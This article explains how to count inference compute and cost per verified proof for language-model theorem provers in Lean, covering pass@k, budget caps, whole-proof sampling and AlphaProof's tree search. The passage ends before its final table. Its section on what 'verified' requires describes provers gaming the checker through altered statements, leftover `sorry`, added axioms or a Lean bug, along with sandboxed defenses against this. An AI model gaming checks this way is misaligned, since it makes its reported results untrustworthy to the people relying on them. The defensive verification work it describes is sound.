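# How much inference compute language-model theorem provers spend per verified proof

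## Machine-checked proofs and what is spent to find them

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Specialists laboriously wrote the first large ones by hand, such as the proof of the four-colour theorem. Language models can now write formal proofs too. Here, a prover means a language model together with any search or tools around it. It generates candidate proofs until the checking program accepts one or the budget runs out.

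Finding a proof takes far more compute than checking one. An ordinary program can check a finished proof without a language model, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check, even with a different program. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes an independent checker that ran 20 to 50% slower than the official one but could still check the entire main library of formal mathematics. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-SFT, a fairly small model, had up to 25,600 tries at each problem of a school-competition test and proved 64.7% of the problems. Only one accepted proof per problem was needed, so all the other tries were wasted, including every try at the problems that stayed unproved. The compute per accepted proof therefore depends heavily on how many tries failed and whether they were counted.

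### A theorem, its proof and the checker

Most of the proofs in question are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and according to Lean's reference manual the aim was to combine convenient automation with a small logical core that other people could implement independently. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem and_flip : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
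  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any two propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The second line is the proof, a small function that takes evidence for P and evidence for Q and returns them in the other order. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use this theorem in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* to explain how Lean works. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the part of Lean called the kernel checks a proof by checking types, much as a compiler does for ordinary code.

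Longer proofs in this style are hard to write, so most authors use tactics instead. A tactic is a short command that builds part of the proof object automatically. For example, `intro P Q h; simp [h]` would also prove the theorem above. The kernel checks the finished object however it was built, so a proof it accepts can be trusted even if an unreliable model wrote it.

Provers also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and results that people have already proved in Lean. Citing the right lemma takes only a few characters, but a model that can't identify it may use much of its budget searching. In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) observed models making long runs of searches for lemmas that do not exist.

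### What "verified" requires, and what it leaves out

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem, so a careful evaluation imposes three further conditions. The first is that the theorem statement must be unchanged, since a prover could otherwise add an assumption that makes it easier to prove.

The second condition rules out `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. It lets an author outline a proof and fill in the gaps later, but a proof that still contains it is incomplete. The third rules out added axioms, because an author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom. The command `#print axioms` checks for both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's manual names three standard axioms as harmless. A leftover `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma several steps back.

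*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to enforce these conditions against a prover that might cheat. The team, whose prover at Meta is also called h1, compiles the original statement in an isolated environment and keeps the result where the prover cannot reach it. They then compile the submitted file in a fresh sandbox without network access. A tool called SafeVerify compares the two results and replays the new declarations through the kernel. Lean's developers offer a similar tool, comparator, and their manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead.

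*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success even though the theorem had never passed the kernel in the ordinary way. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a well-known 2025 prover, depended on this bug.

Evaluators still disagree about whether to accept some proofs, such as those that use the tactic `native_decide`. This tactic settles a calculation by running compiled code, so the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. SafeVerify rejects such proofs. The evaluation company Vals AI now accepts them in its *ProofBench* (2026), after earlier rejecting them, and the change affected the results of seven models by one problem each. That effect is small, but compute per proof depends on the acceptance rule because the total is divided by the number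 of accepted proofs.

Even the strictest check doesn't establish whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula that looks right may express something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five widely used problem sets and their variants. They collected 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. In one problem, the hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them.

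These faults can make the compute used per proof misleadingly low or high. A statement with contradictory hypotheses takes almost no compute to prove, while a false one can use up the whole budget. In its original run with GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The maintainers later corrected the statement of one of the remaining two, and h1 then proved it in seven of eight new attempts. Moalla and colleagues let their prover submit disproofs as well as proofs, and so discovered that a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis. The formal statement of a known theorem can be checked against a textbook, but there is usually no such reference for a statement about what an AI system may safely do.

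Acceptance doesn't measure style either. Lean's own public leaderboard counts any solution that is correct and passes comparator, even if it is unreadable.

### From attempts to a cost per proof

A sample is one complete candidate proof generated by a model. An attempt is one run of a prover on one problem, and it can involve a single sample or thousands of model calls. The usual measure of success, pass@k, is the share of problems for which the checker accepts at least one of k samples or attempts.

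Equal values of k do not mean equal compute, because an attempt can be almost any size. Moalla and colleagues give two examples from PutnamBench. The developers of the provers Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase both published their results as pass@1, but one Goedel-Architect attempt allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, and one AxProverBase attempt allows 50 rounds of work by an agent. Developers of provers that build a proof step by step count search passes, proof states or expansions instead, and *From Solvers to Research* warns that such budgets generally have no common pass@k equivalent.

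Money is a better common measure, provided that it includes the failures. A budget cap is the most that a prover may spend on one problem before it gives up. The cost per verified proof is then:

**cost per verified proof = total spent on all problems ÷ number of proofs accepted**

Compute per verified proof also equals the average compute per problem divided by the share of problems solved, which helps when a paper reports only those two numbers.

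Suppose a prover attempts ten problems. It would need $0.20, $0.30, $0.50, $0.80, $1.20, $2.50, $4.50 and $16 to prove the first eight, and it would never prove the last two. With a cap of $10 per problem, it proves seven problems for $10 in total and spends $10 on each of the other three without finding a proof. The total is $40 for seven proofs, or $5.71 per proof. Averaging over only the successful problems would give $1.43, a quarter of the true figure.

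| Budget cap | Proofs accepted | Total spent | Average over successes only | Average per problem | Cost per verified proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 | $7.80 | $0.45 | $0.78 | $1.95 |
| $10 | 7 | $40.00 | $1.43 | $4.00 | $5.71 |
| $20 | 8 | $66.00 | $3.25 | $6.60 | $8.25 |

The cost per verified proof ranges from $1.95 to $8.25 across the rows, even though every row uses the same prover and problems. A cost figure is therefore hard to interpret without its cap.

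All three kinds of average occur in the literature, sometimes in the same table. Moalla and colleagues follow each problem set's convention to compare their results with published ones, so some of their figures are averages over all problems and others are averages over successes. Vals AI averages over all problems, including failures.

Dividing the cost per problem by the share of problems solved can change which system looks cheap. In results that Ravi and colleagues published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1.34 per problem and solved 33.5% of them, so each verified proof cost $4.00. DeepSeek V3.2 in its "thinking" setting cost only $0.13 per problem but solved 3%, which makes about $4.33 per proof. GPT-5 Nano cost $0.40 per proof by the same arithmetic, but it solved only 12.5% of the problems and may have proved mainly the easy ones. Costs per verified proof are comparable only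 if the provers attempted the same problems and solved roughly the same share.

### Five units of spending

Developers report their spending in samples, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), chip time, money or elapsed time. There is no fixed rate for converting between these units.

Converting samples to tokens requires the average sample length and, for an agent, the amount of text it rereads at every step. Converting tokens to money requires knowing what kind they were, because suppliers charge separately for new input, cached input (text the model has already processed, billed at a reduced price) and output. In the price list that Moalla and colleagues use, a million tokens of GPT-5.5 cost $5 as new input, $0.50 as cached input and $30 as output. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, output costs a hundred times as much as cached input. Costs also differ between models. On ProofBench,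 Claude Opus 5.5 used about 262,000 tokens per problem and cost $0.96, while GPT-6 Luna used nearly five times as many and cost $0.04.

A laboratory that runs its own model naturally measures compute in chip time. Hubert and colleagues report the budgets of Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, in time on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. They range from two TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem, a factor of 360,000. Converting these budgets to dollars requires a rental price for that generation of chip, and converting them to waiting time requires the number of chips, since 50 TPU-days can mean one day on 50 chips or seven weeks on one. The budgets also exclude the roughly 80,000 TPU-days used for AlphaProof's main training, which a full account would spread over all the proofs it ever finds.

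Dollar figures are less solid than they look, because they are often token counts multiplied by a list price. Moalla and colleagues say their figures measure token use at stated prices, not what they actually paid. Elapsed time depends on the speed of the service, how much work runs in parallel and, to some extent, the checker's own running time. GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3 each used roughly a million tokens or a little more per problem on ProofBench, but GPT-6 Sol took five minutes on average and Kimi K3 took more than half an hour.

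### The problem sets

Four groups of problems supply nearly all the cost figures.

- miniF2F consists of 488 problems from school competitions, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives the size of its test half as 244.
- PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates.
- The IMO itself sets six problems a year for the world's best school students, and developers use either a single year's paper or a collection of past problems.
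- ProofBench draws on graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, and Vals AI keeps the 100 problems of its test set private.

Scores on several of these sets are at or near the maximum. Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244 miniF2F test problems in July 2025. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September 2026. In March 2026 the best model on ProofBench solved 33.5% of an earlier version with 200 problems. By 29 October, four systems had reached 100% on the current version, at between $0.56 and $9.35 per problem.

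## Counting the cost of sampling whole proofs

The simplest kind of prover writes a complete proof in one pass. If Lean rejects it, the prover writes another from the theorem statement, without access to the failed draft. The total compute is the number of samples multiplied by their average length in tokens and the computation per token.

### How training changes the number of samples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its first two provers in 2024. It trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1 on a large set of machine-generated Lean proofs. For V1.5 it added reinforcement learning, using Lean's verification result as the reward. Doubling the number of samples per problem from 32 to 64 raised V1.5's miniF2F score only from 48% to 48.8%, according to Kim and Yun (2026) in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

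*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the next version of its prover to write harder proofs in a single draft. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, sketched each proof as a chain of smaller claims, with `sorry` in place of the details. A prover with 7 billion parameters then proved the claims one at a time. When this worked on a problem that the small prover couldn't solve whole, the team joined the pieces into a complete proof, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and trained the large prover on the result. The team then used reinforcement learning, sampling 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems per round.

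Kimina-Prover, which the research group Numina and the Kimi team released in 2025, also reasons at length before it gives a final proof. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers worked in the opposite direction, collecting finished formal proofs and having general models reconstruct the reasoning that might have led to them.

Further training can make resampling less productive. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that late in training their prover's pass@1 rose while its pass@32 fell, because its outputs became less varied. Suppose a prover has a 30% chance per sample of solving each of two problems. With 32 samples it will almost certainly solve both. If further training changes those chances to 90% and zero, the average success rate for a single sample rises from 30% to 45%, but 32 samples now solve only one of the two problems. The team restored some of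 the variety by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from.

The newest prover of this type, Pythagoras-Prover, was released in June 2026 in 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Its developers trained it on about 800,000 examples with Lean-checked proofs, in order of difficulty, and later on about two million examples that included altered versions of the same theorems. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that this last stage raised the larger model's miniF2F score at 32 samples from 84.0% to 89.8%. The number of problems on which all 32 samples failed therefore fell from 39 to 25.

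### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k samples on a problem gives only a yes or a no, which depends heavily on luck. A steadier method is to draw n samples, with n larger than k, and count the number c that Lean accepts. The estimate is then:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n all fail. If one of eight samples succeeds, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%. The score for a problem set is the average over its problems.

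This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true probability, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each sample succeeds independently with probability p. Substituting the observed success rate for p in this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 41%.

When n equals k, the estimator gives each problem a 1 if any sample succeeds and a 0 otherwise. Ren and colleagues report margins of error for their miniF2F scores at 1, 32 and 1,024 samples but not at 8,192, presumably because they drew only one set that large. Each problem is worth 0.4 percentage points on this test, so a single lucky sample may explain small differences between provers at their largest budgets.

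### Stopping at the first success

A pass@8192 score allows up to 8,192 samples per problem, but sampling stops far short of that limit on most problems.

The prover draws sample number j + 1 only if the first j samples all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^j. Adding these probabilities up to the cap k gives the expected number of samples:

**expected samples = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k) ÷ p**

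If p is zero, the number is simply k.

| Chance that one sample succeeds | Chance of a proof within 8,192 samples | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 1% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 56% | 5,592 |
| 0 | 0 | 8,192 |

Dividing the expected number of samples by the chance of success gives 1/p samples per proof, whatever the cap. So if every problem were equally hard, a higher cap would produce more proofs at the same average number of samples per proof. Real problem sets contain some problems on which p is zero or close to it, and each of those uses every sample the cap allows without producing a proof.

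Researchers often use more compute than a user would, because the unbiased estimator also requires samples drawn after the first success. Drawing a full set of 8,192 samples for each of the 244 miniF2F test problems produces almost two million samples.

### Results by sample budget

The table shows the percentage of miniF2F test problems that each prover solved at several values of k.

| Prover | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
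|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | 52.9 | 68.9 | 77.9 | – | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 58.6 | 75.6 | 79.9 | – | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 61.9 | 82.4 | 86.6 | – | 88.9 |
| Kimina-Prover, 70B | – | 84.0 | 87.7 | – | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | – | 84.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | – | 88.1 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B | – | 86.1 | 88.1 | 89.8 | – |
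| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | – | 89.8 | 92.6 | 93.03 | – |

The figures for Kimina come from Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues. All these evaluations used versions of miniF2F in which Kimina's developers had corrected faulty statements, but DeepSeek changed one further test problem, so the comparison is slightly inexact. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had the same score at 8,192 samples per problem as at 4,096, so the second 4,096 samples on each unsolved problem yielded no new proofs.

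PutnamBench is much harder for these provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solved 22 problems with 32 samples, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024 (47 in later comparisons). Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 43 with 32 samples. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 48 with 32 samples, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. PutnamBench grew from 644 to 672 problems over this period, which hardly affects the ranking.

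### What the failures add

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 217 of the 244 miniF2F problems within 8,192 samples per problem. The other 27 used 27 × 8,192 = 221,184 samples, or about 1,019 for each verified proof, not counting the samples used on solved problems.

Pythagoras-Prover-32B proved 227 problems and left 17 unsolved after 2,048 samples each. The unsolved problems add only about 153 samples per proof. It failed less often, but most of the difference comes from its lower sample cap.

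The published scores also put limits on the samples spent on the solved problems. Every problem still open after j samples needs another one, so the average number of samples per problem is the sum of the unsolved shares:

**average samples per problem = the sum of (1 − pass@j) for j from 0 to k − 1**

Here pass@0 is zero. Developers publish pass@j at only a few points, but the score can't fall as samples are added, so the published scores on either side of a gap bound the values in between. For DeepSeek's prover at a cap of 8,192 samples per problem, the sum is 933 to 1,148 samples per problem, or 1,050 to 1,290 per verified proof. The 27 problems it failed to prove account for at least 79% of these samples. If the prover never stopped early, it would use about 9,200 samples per verified proof.

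By the same method, with both models capped at 2,048 samples, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B needs between 186 and 222 samples per verified proof and Pythagoras-Prover-32B needs between 160 and 225. Raising the cap to 8,192 increases Goedel's figure to over 700.

All these figures may be too low for unfamiliar problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* includes a test of five provers on altered miniF2F problems, with renamed variables and changed numbers or structure, and all five did worse on them than on the originals. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras model fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. With 32 samples per problem, the samples spent on problems it failed to prove add 3.7 samples per verified proof on the original set and 5.6 on the altered one. Some of the altered problems may simply be harder, so memorised solutions may not explain the whole gap.

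### From samples to tokens and operations

Samples differ greatly in length. Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B averages 6,752 output tokens on miniF2F when it reasons before writing the proof and 762 when it writes the proof directly. On PutnamBench, Pythagoras-Prover averaged 18,742 tokens per sample, and Goedel-Prover-V2's first drafts averaged 18,368.

Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter is active. DeepSeek's prover is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them per token. One sample then takes:

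- about 6,752 × 2 × 37 billion = 5.0 × 10¹⁴ operations for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B
- about 18,742 × 2 × 32 billion = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations for Pythagoras-Prover-32B

At these lengths, a sample from the "671B" model therefore needs less than half as many operations as one from the 32B model. *Pythagoras-Prover* emphasises that its 4-billion-parameter model is roughly 167 times smaller than DeepSeek's, but it is only about nine times smaller in active parameters, which matter more for the operation count.

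The next table shows these conversions for miniF2F. The sample counts are ranges derived from the published scores, and the token and operation counts are estimates.

| Prover | Cap | Samples per verified proof | Tokens per verified proof (estimated) | Operations per verified proof (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 1,024 | 161–216 | 1.1–1.5 million | 0.8–1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
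| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1,024 | 97–131 | 1.8–2.4 million | 1.1–1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 1,024 | 84–144 | 1.6–2.7 million | 1.0–1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 8,192 | 1,050–1,290 | 7.1–8.7 million | 5.2–6.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 8,192 | 705–746 | 13–14 million | 8.3–8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 2,048 | 160–225 | 3.0–4.2 million | 1.9–2.7 × 10¹⁷ |

At a cap of 1,024, all three provers use roughly 10¹⁷ operations per proof, but the estimates aren't precise enough to rank them. DeepSeek's average draft length covers both easy and hard problems, but most of the samples counted go to problems it never solves, where drafts are probably longer. If every draft reached 32,768 tokens, the limit used in training, DeepSeek's totals would be almost five times higher. The lengths for Goedel and Pythagoras come from PutnamBench and may be too high for miniF2F.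 Both provers are limited to 30,000 tokens per draft, so their totals could rise by a factor of 1.6 at most.

Long reasoning saves tokens on hard problems but not on easy ones. With one sample per problem, DeepSeek's large model solves 59.5% of miniF2F in its direct mode and 61.9% in its reasoning mode. That works out to roughly 1,300 tokens per proof in the direct mode and 10,900 in the reasoning mode. But the direct mode reaches only 78.3% with 8,192 samples, while the reasoning mode reaches 82.4% with 32. On a problem that uses every sample, the reasoning mode takes about 216,000 tokens and the direct mode about 6.2 million.

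The same model on the same test can therefore use anywhere from about 10¹⁴ operations per proof, with one short draft per problem, to more than 5 × 10¹⁷. The single-draft setting leaves two fifths of the problems unproved.

The operation count leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. In the simplest design, this work grows with the square of the draft's length. The count also doesn't reflect how much of the hardware's capacity sits idle. In a test on Nvidia H100 chips with small batches, the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras model generated only 4.1 tokens per second per chip, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on a chip with a peak rate close to 10¹⁵. A commercial service would process many more requests at once, but dividing an operation count by a chip's peak speed will still greatly underestimate the running time.

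### Where resampling stops paying

On PutnamBench, unsolved problems account for almost all the compute. Pythagoras-Prover-32B left 579 of the 672 problems unsolved after 2,048 samples each, which adds about 12,750 samples to each of its 93 proofs. At its measured average length, that is about 240 million tokens and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per proof, more than fifty times its miniF2F figure. With a cap of 1,024 samples per problem, DeepSeek's failures add about 12,500 samples per proof, counting the 649 problems that ran on its version of Lean.

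Proof length is part of the reason, because a whole-proof prover has to get every step right in the same draft. Kim and Yun point out that after one wrong step, everything the model writes builds on an invalid beginning, so their training method treats all the later steps as failures too.

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes expensive. Suppose each step is correct with probability 95%, independently of the others.

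| Steps in the proof | Chance of a flawless draft | Expected samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | about 28,500 |

Each draft of a longer proof also takes more tokens, so total tokens rise faster than the last column. Steps in real proofs are not independent, and a model that reasons first can catch some of its own mistakes before it writes them down. Both effects change the numbers, but sampling whole proofs still carries a penalty because every step must be right in the same draft.

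A prover can also get stuck because it never proposes the right idea, regardless of the proof's length. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Kimina model on 660 PutnamBench problems. It solved 10 with 64 samples per problem, and still 10 with 128 or 256. Going from 64 to 256 took up to 124,800 extra samples on the unsolved problems and produced no additional proof. Li and colleagues argue that every draft comes from the same fixed distribution, so a proof far from what the model usually writes may need a prohibitive number of samples. The model's mistakes were also repetitive. On miniF2F, three kinds of error message made up more than half of the total.

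That result comes from a small prover with a modest budget and doesn't set a general limit. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 59 PutnamBench problems with 64 samples and 88 with 1,024. Starting fresh also has an advantage over repairing a failed draft, since a repair may keep the flawed plan. Even so, 93 is a small share of PutnamBench's 672 problems, all of which several newer systems of other kinds have reportedly solved.

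In the simple model above, a prover that can save its progress needs far fewer drafts. If it could have the first 100 steps of a 200-step proof checked and kept before writing the second 100, it would need about 340 half-length drafts instead of 28,500 full-length ones. DeepSeek's own training gives some support for this. With DeepSeek-V3 dividing the problems into smaller claims, the 7-billion-parameter prover solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems by proving one claim at a time, close to the 671-billion-parameter model's 91.0%. Both models had trained on those problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would do on new ones.

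## Counting the cost of tree search and test-time training

A tree-search prover saves its progress after every step. The model proposes one tactic and Lean runs it immediately, so a wrong step wastes a short piece of text instead of a whole proof draft. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known prover of this type.

### How a search builds a proof

Lean keeps a list of open goals, the statements that still need proof. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses the example of proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One tactic splits each number into two cases, zero and nonzero, which leaves four goals.

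The search records goals and tactics as a tree. A goal with several possible tactics is an OR node, because only one of them has to work. A tactic that leaves several goals is an AND node, because the prover has to prove all of them.

Working on the goals separately saves compute in the same way that keeping finished steps does. If a model has a 10% chance of closing each of the four goals in one try, it needs about 40 tries in total on average, instead of 10,000 complete drafts.

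Some goals must be solved together because they share a variable. For example, to prove 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number m, a prover must show that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. If it chooses m = 7 to prove the first goal, the second becomes false.

GPT-f (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) established a simple way to choose the next branch. As *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes it, the search adds up the log probabilities of the steps leading to each unexplored state and expands the state with the highest total. Each expansion samples a fixed number of new steps, so the budget is that number times the number of expansions. The total doesn't measure how much of the proof remains, and it falls with every step, so three steps with a probability of 50% each score lower than one step with a probability of 13%.

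*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a search that also uses estimates of how promising each state is. Each round selects a partial proof, expands its open goals and passes the new estimates back towards the root. Kripner and Straka estimate that training this prover takes 1,260 days on one Nvidia A100 chip, and they treat the compute needed to run it as negligible in comparison.

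### What one simulation costs

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates the value of the position, which depends on how many steps remain. One simulation, or round of search, has four stages:

1. The search starts at the theorem and follows the highest-scoring branches down to a state it has not yet expanded.
2. The network samples six tactics for that state and estimates its value.
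3. Lean runs the tactics, and the search discards any that fail.
4. The search updates the values of all the states on the path back to the theorem.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the scoring rule for an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. For a tactic that the search has already tried, it is:

**score = 0.99^s + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)**

Here s is the estimated number of steps left after the tactic, and P is the tactic's share of the model's probability. N counts the visits to the current state, and n counts the visits to the state the tactic leads to. The first term is 0.91 with nine steps left and 0.61 with 49. The second term favours tactics the search has rarely followed. Its weight c starts near zero and passes 1 only after about 5,500 visits with the settings Hubert and colleagues list for AlphaProof. A short search therefore relies mainly on the value estimates.

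In Wang and colleagues' prover, the value of an AND node depends only on its hardest unsolved goal. If a node has four unsolved goals of ten steps each, its value reflects ten steps, although the prover has to find forty. The value therefore measures the depth of the remaining proof and can greatly underestimate the work left.

The value estimate also contributed little, since the prover solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with it and 193 without it. Replacing the component that suggests library lemmas reduced the count more, to 185 with one of Lean's two rule-based selectors and 165 with the other.

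The first six tactics sampled at a state may all be poor, so the search can return to the state and sample more. Wang and colleagues allow a new batch when the number of batches so far is at most C × N^0.6, where N is the number of visits to the state. With AlphaProof's setting of C = 0.01, a state would need about 2,150 visits to get a second batch. With the 0.05 that Wang and colleagues use, it needs about 150. Under this rule, an AlphaProof search of a few hundred simulations can only find a proof that uses the first six tactics sampled at each state.

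The published network sizes give a rough upper estimate of the computation. In pre-training, AlphaProof's network took up to 1,024 tokens of input and produced up to 256 tokens of output. At those lengths, a simulation that reads the goals once and generates six tactics would process 2,560 tokens. This takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, roughly an eightieth of the computation for one Pythagoras-Prover-32B draft. A search of 16,000 simulations, the cap in AlphaProof's main training, would take up to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

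This count leaves out the time Lean spends running tactics, which can be substantial. Wang and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter prover up to 32 searches per problem, with up to 8,192 simulations in each. The whole miniF2F test took about three hours on 32 A100 chips and 800 processor cores. The run verified 195 proofs, using an average of about half an A100-hour and 12 core-hours per proof, including failed attempts.

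If every failed search ran to its cap, the unsolved problems alone used 12.8 million simulations. On that assumption, one simulation took at most 27 milliseconds of A100 time and 0.7 seconds of CPU-core time.

*NanoProof* describes a smaller test of the same kind, in which Kripner and Straka's billion-parameter prover ran up to 16 searches per problem, each with 512 simulations. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F in 11 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators, which is about 21 accelerator-minutes per verified proof.

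Simulations aren't a stable unit of compute even within one prover. On problems that Wang and colleagues' prover could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the training cut the average proof length from 21.7 steps to 5.2. But the steps grew longer, and the median time to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. The training rewarded proofs with fewer tactics, so the model learned to pack several operations into each tactic. AlphaProof likewise proved a 2020 IMO inequality in two tactics, the second of which uses an automatic solver for most of the work.

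Raising the simulation cap helped Wang and colleagues' prover very little. It solved 188 problems with a cap of 512 simulations per search and 195 with a cap of 8,192. The simulations used on unsolved problems rose from about 4,900 per verified proof to about 66,000. Like the whole-proof samplers, this prover used most of a large budget on problems it never solved.

### Training on the problem itself

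Tree search doesn't change the model, so a network that has proposed bad tactics for an hour will propose much the same ones in the next hour. Rute (2024) made this point in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a few days after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's IMO results. He argued that the branches of a search share the opening steps of a proof but little else.

Test-time reinforcement learning trains the network further while the system works on a single problem. The system generates many variants of the target problem. For an inequality in four variables, a variant could have only three variables or an extra hypothesis. The prover searches for proofs of these variants, and each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data. The retrained network then tries harder variants and the target again, until it proves the target or uses up its budget.

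Training on easier variants of the target theorem can help because the target gives no useful training signal until the prover has solved it. The prover can find accepted proofs of easier variants much sooner, and some of those proofs may use ideas needed to prove the target. If the variants are all too hard, or are easy for reasons that don't carry over, the compute spent on them doesn't help prove the target.

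Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaProof generates and learns from millions of variants. If a budget of 500 TPU-days covered two million of them, each would get about 22 TPU-seconds on average for search and training combined. Most variants must therefore get very short searches.

Hard variants get larger searches quickly under the test-time settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement. In main training, a problem starts with 250 simulations and gets 17% more after each failure, so it reaches the cap of 16,000 after 27 failures and about 100,000 simulations. At test time, the search starts with 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it reaches the cap after seven failures and 15,875 simulations.

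A quarter of the data in test-time training comes from Mathlib proofs and the main model's earlier output, compared with a tenth from Mathlib in main training. This data is presumably meant to stop the network from forgetting general skills while it specialises.

Test-time training uses compute on one problem, and the results don't help with others unless they are closely related. Developers sometimes skip this training. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tested a slightly updated AlphaProof with tree search alone, alongside AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system that cost up to $100 per problem.

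### The 2024 IMO run

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company used test-time training at the 2024 Olympiad. People first translated the six problems into formal language. AlphaProof then proved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after it received the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below a gold medal.

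The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion that Wieser (2024) opened, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days.

Three days would be enough to spend 500 TPU-days on one problem if the laboratory used 167 chips.

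Four of the problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. According to the Nature paper, as quoted by a reader in Wieser's (2025) thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generate hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python before AlphaProof started on the proofs. The candidates included the correct answer to all four problems. Each wrong candidate gives a false theorem, so AlphaProof presumably spent some compute on ruling those out.

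The same thread contains an unanswered question about Problem 2. One figure in the paper marks the problem as unsolved, while another shows AlphaProof's complete proof. The first figure may come from a later benchmark run. If so, the budgets of the benchmark runs may not match what the contest required.

### Solve rates at four budgets

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems and Putnam problems at four compute budgets. AlphaProof used only tree search at the two smaller budgets and added test-time reinforcement learning at the two larger ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

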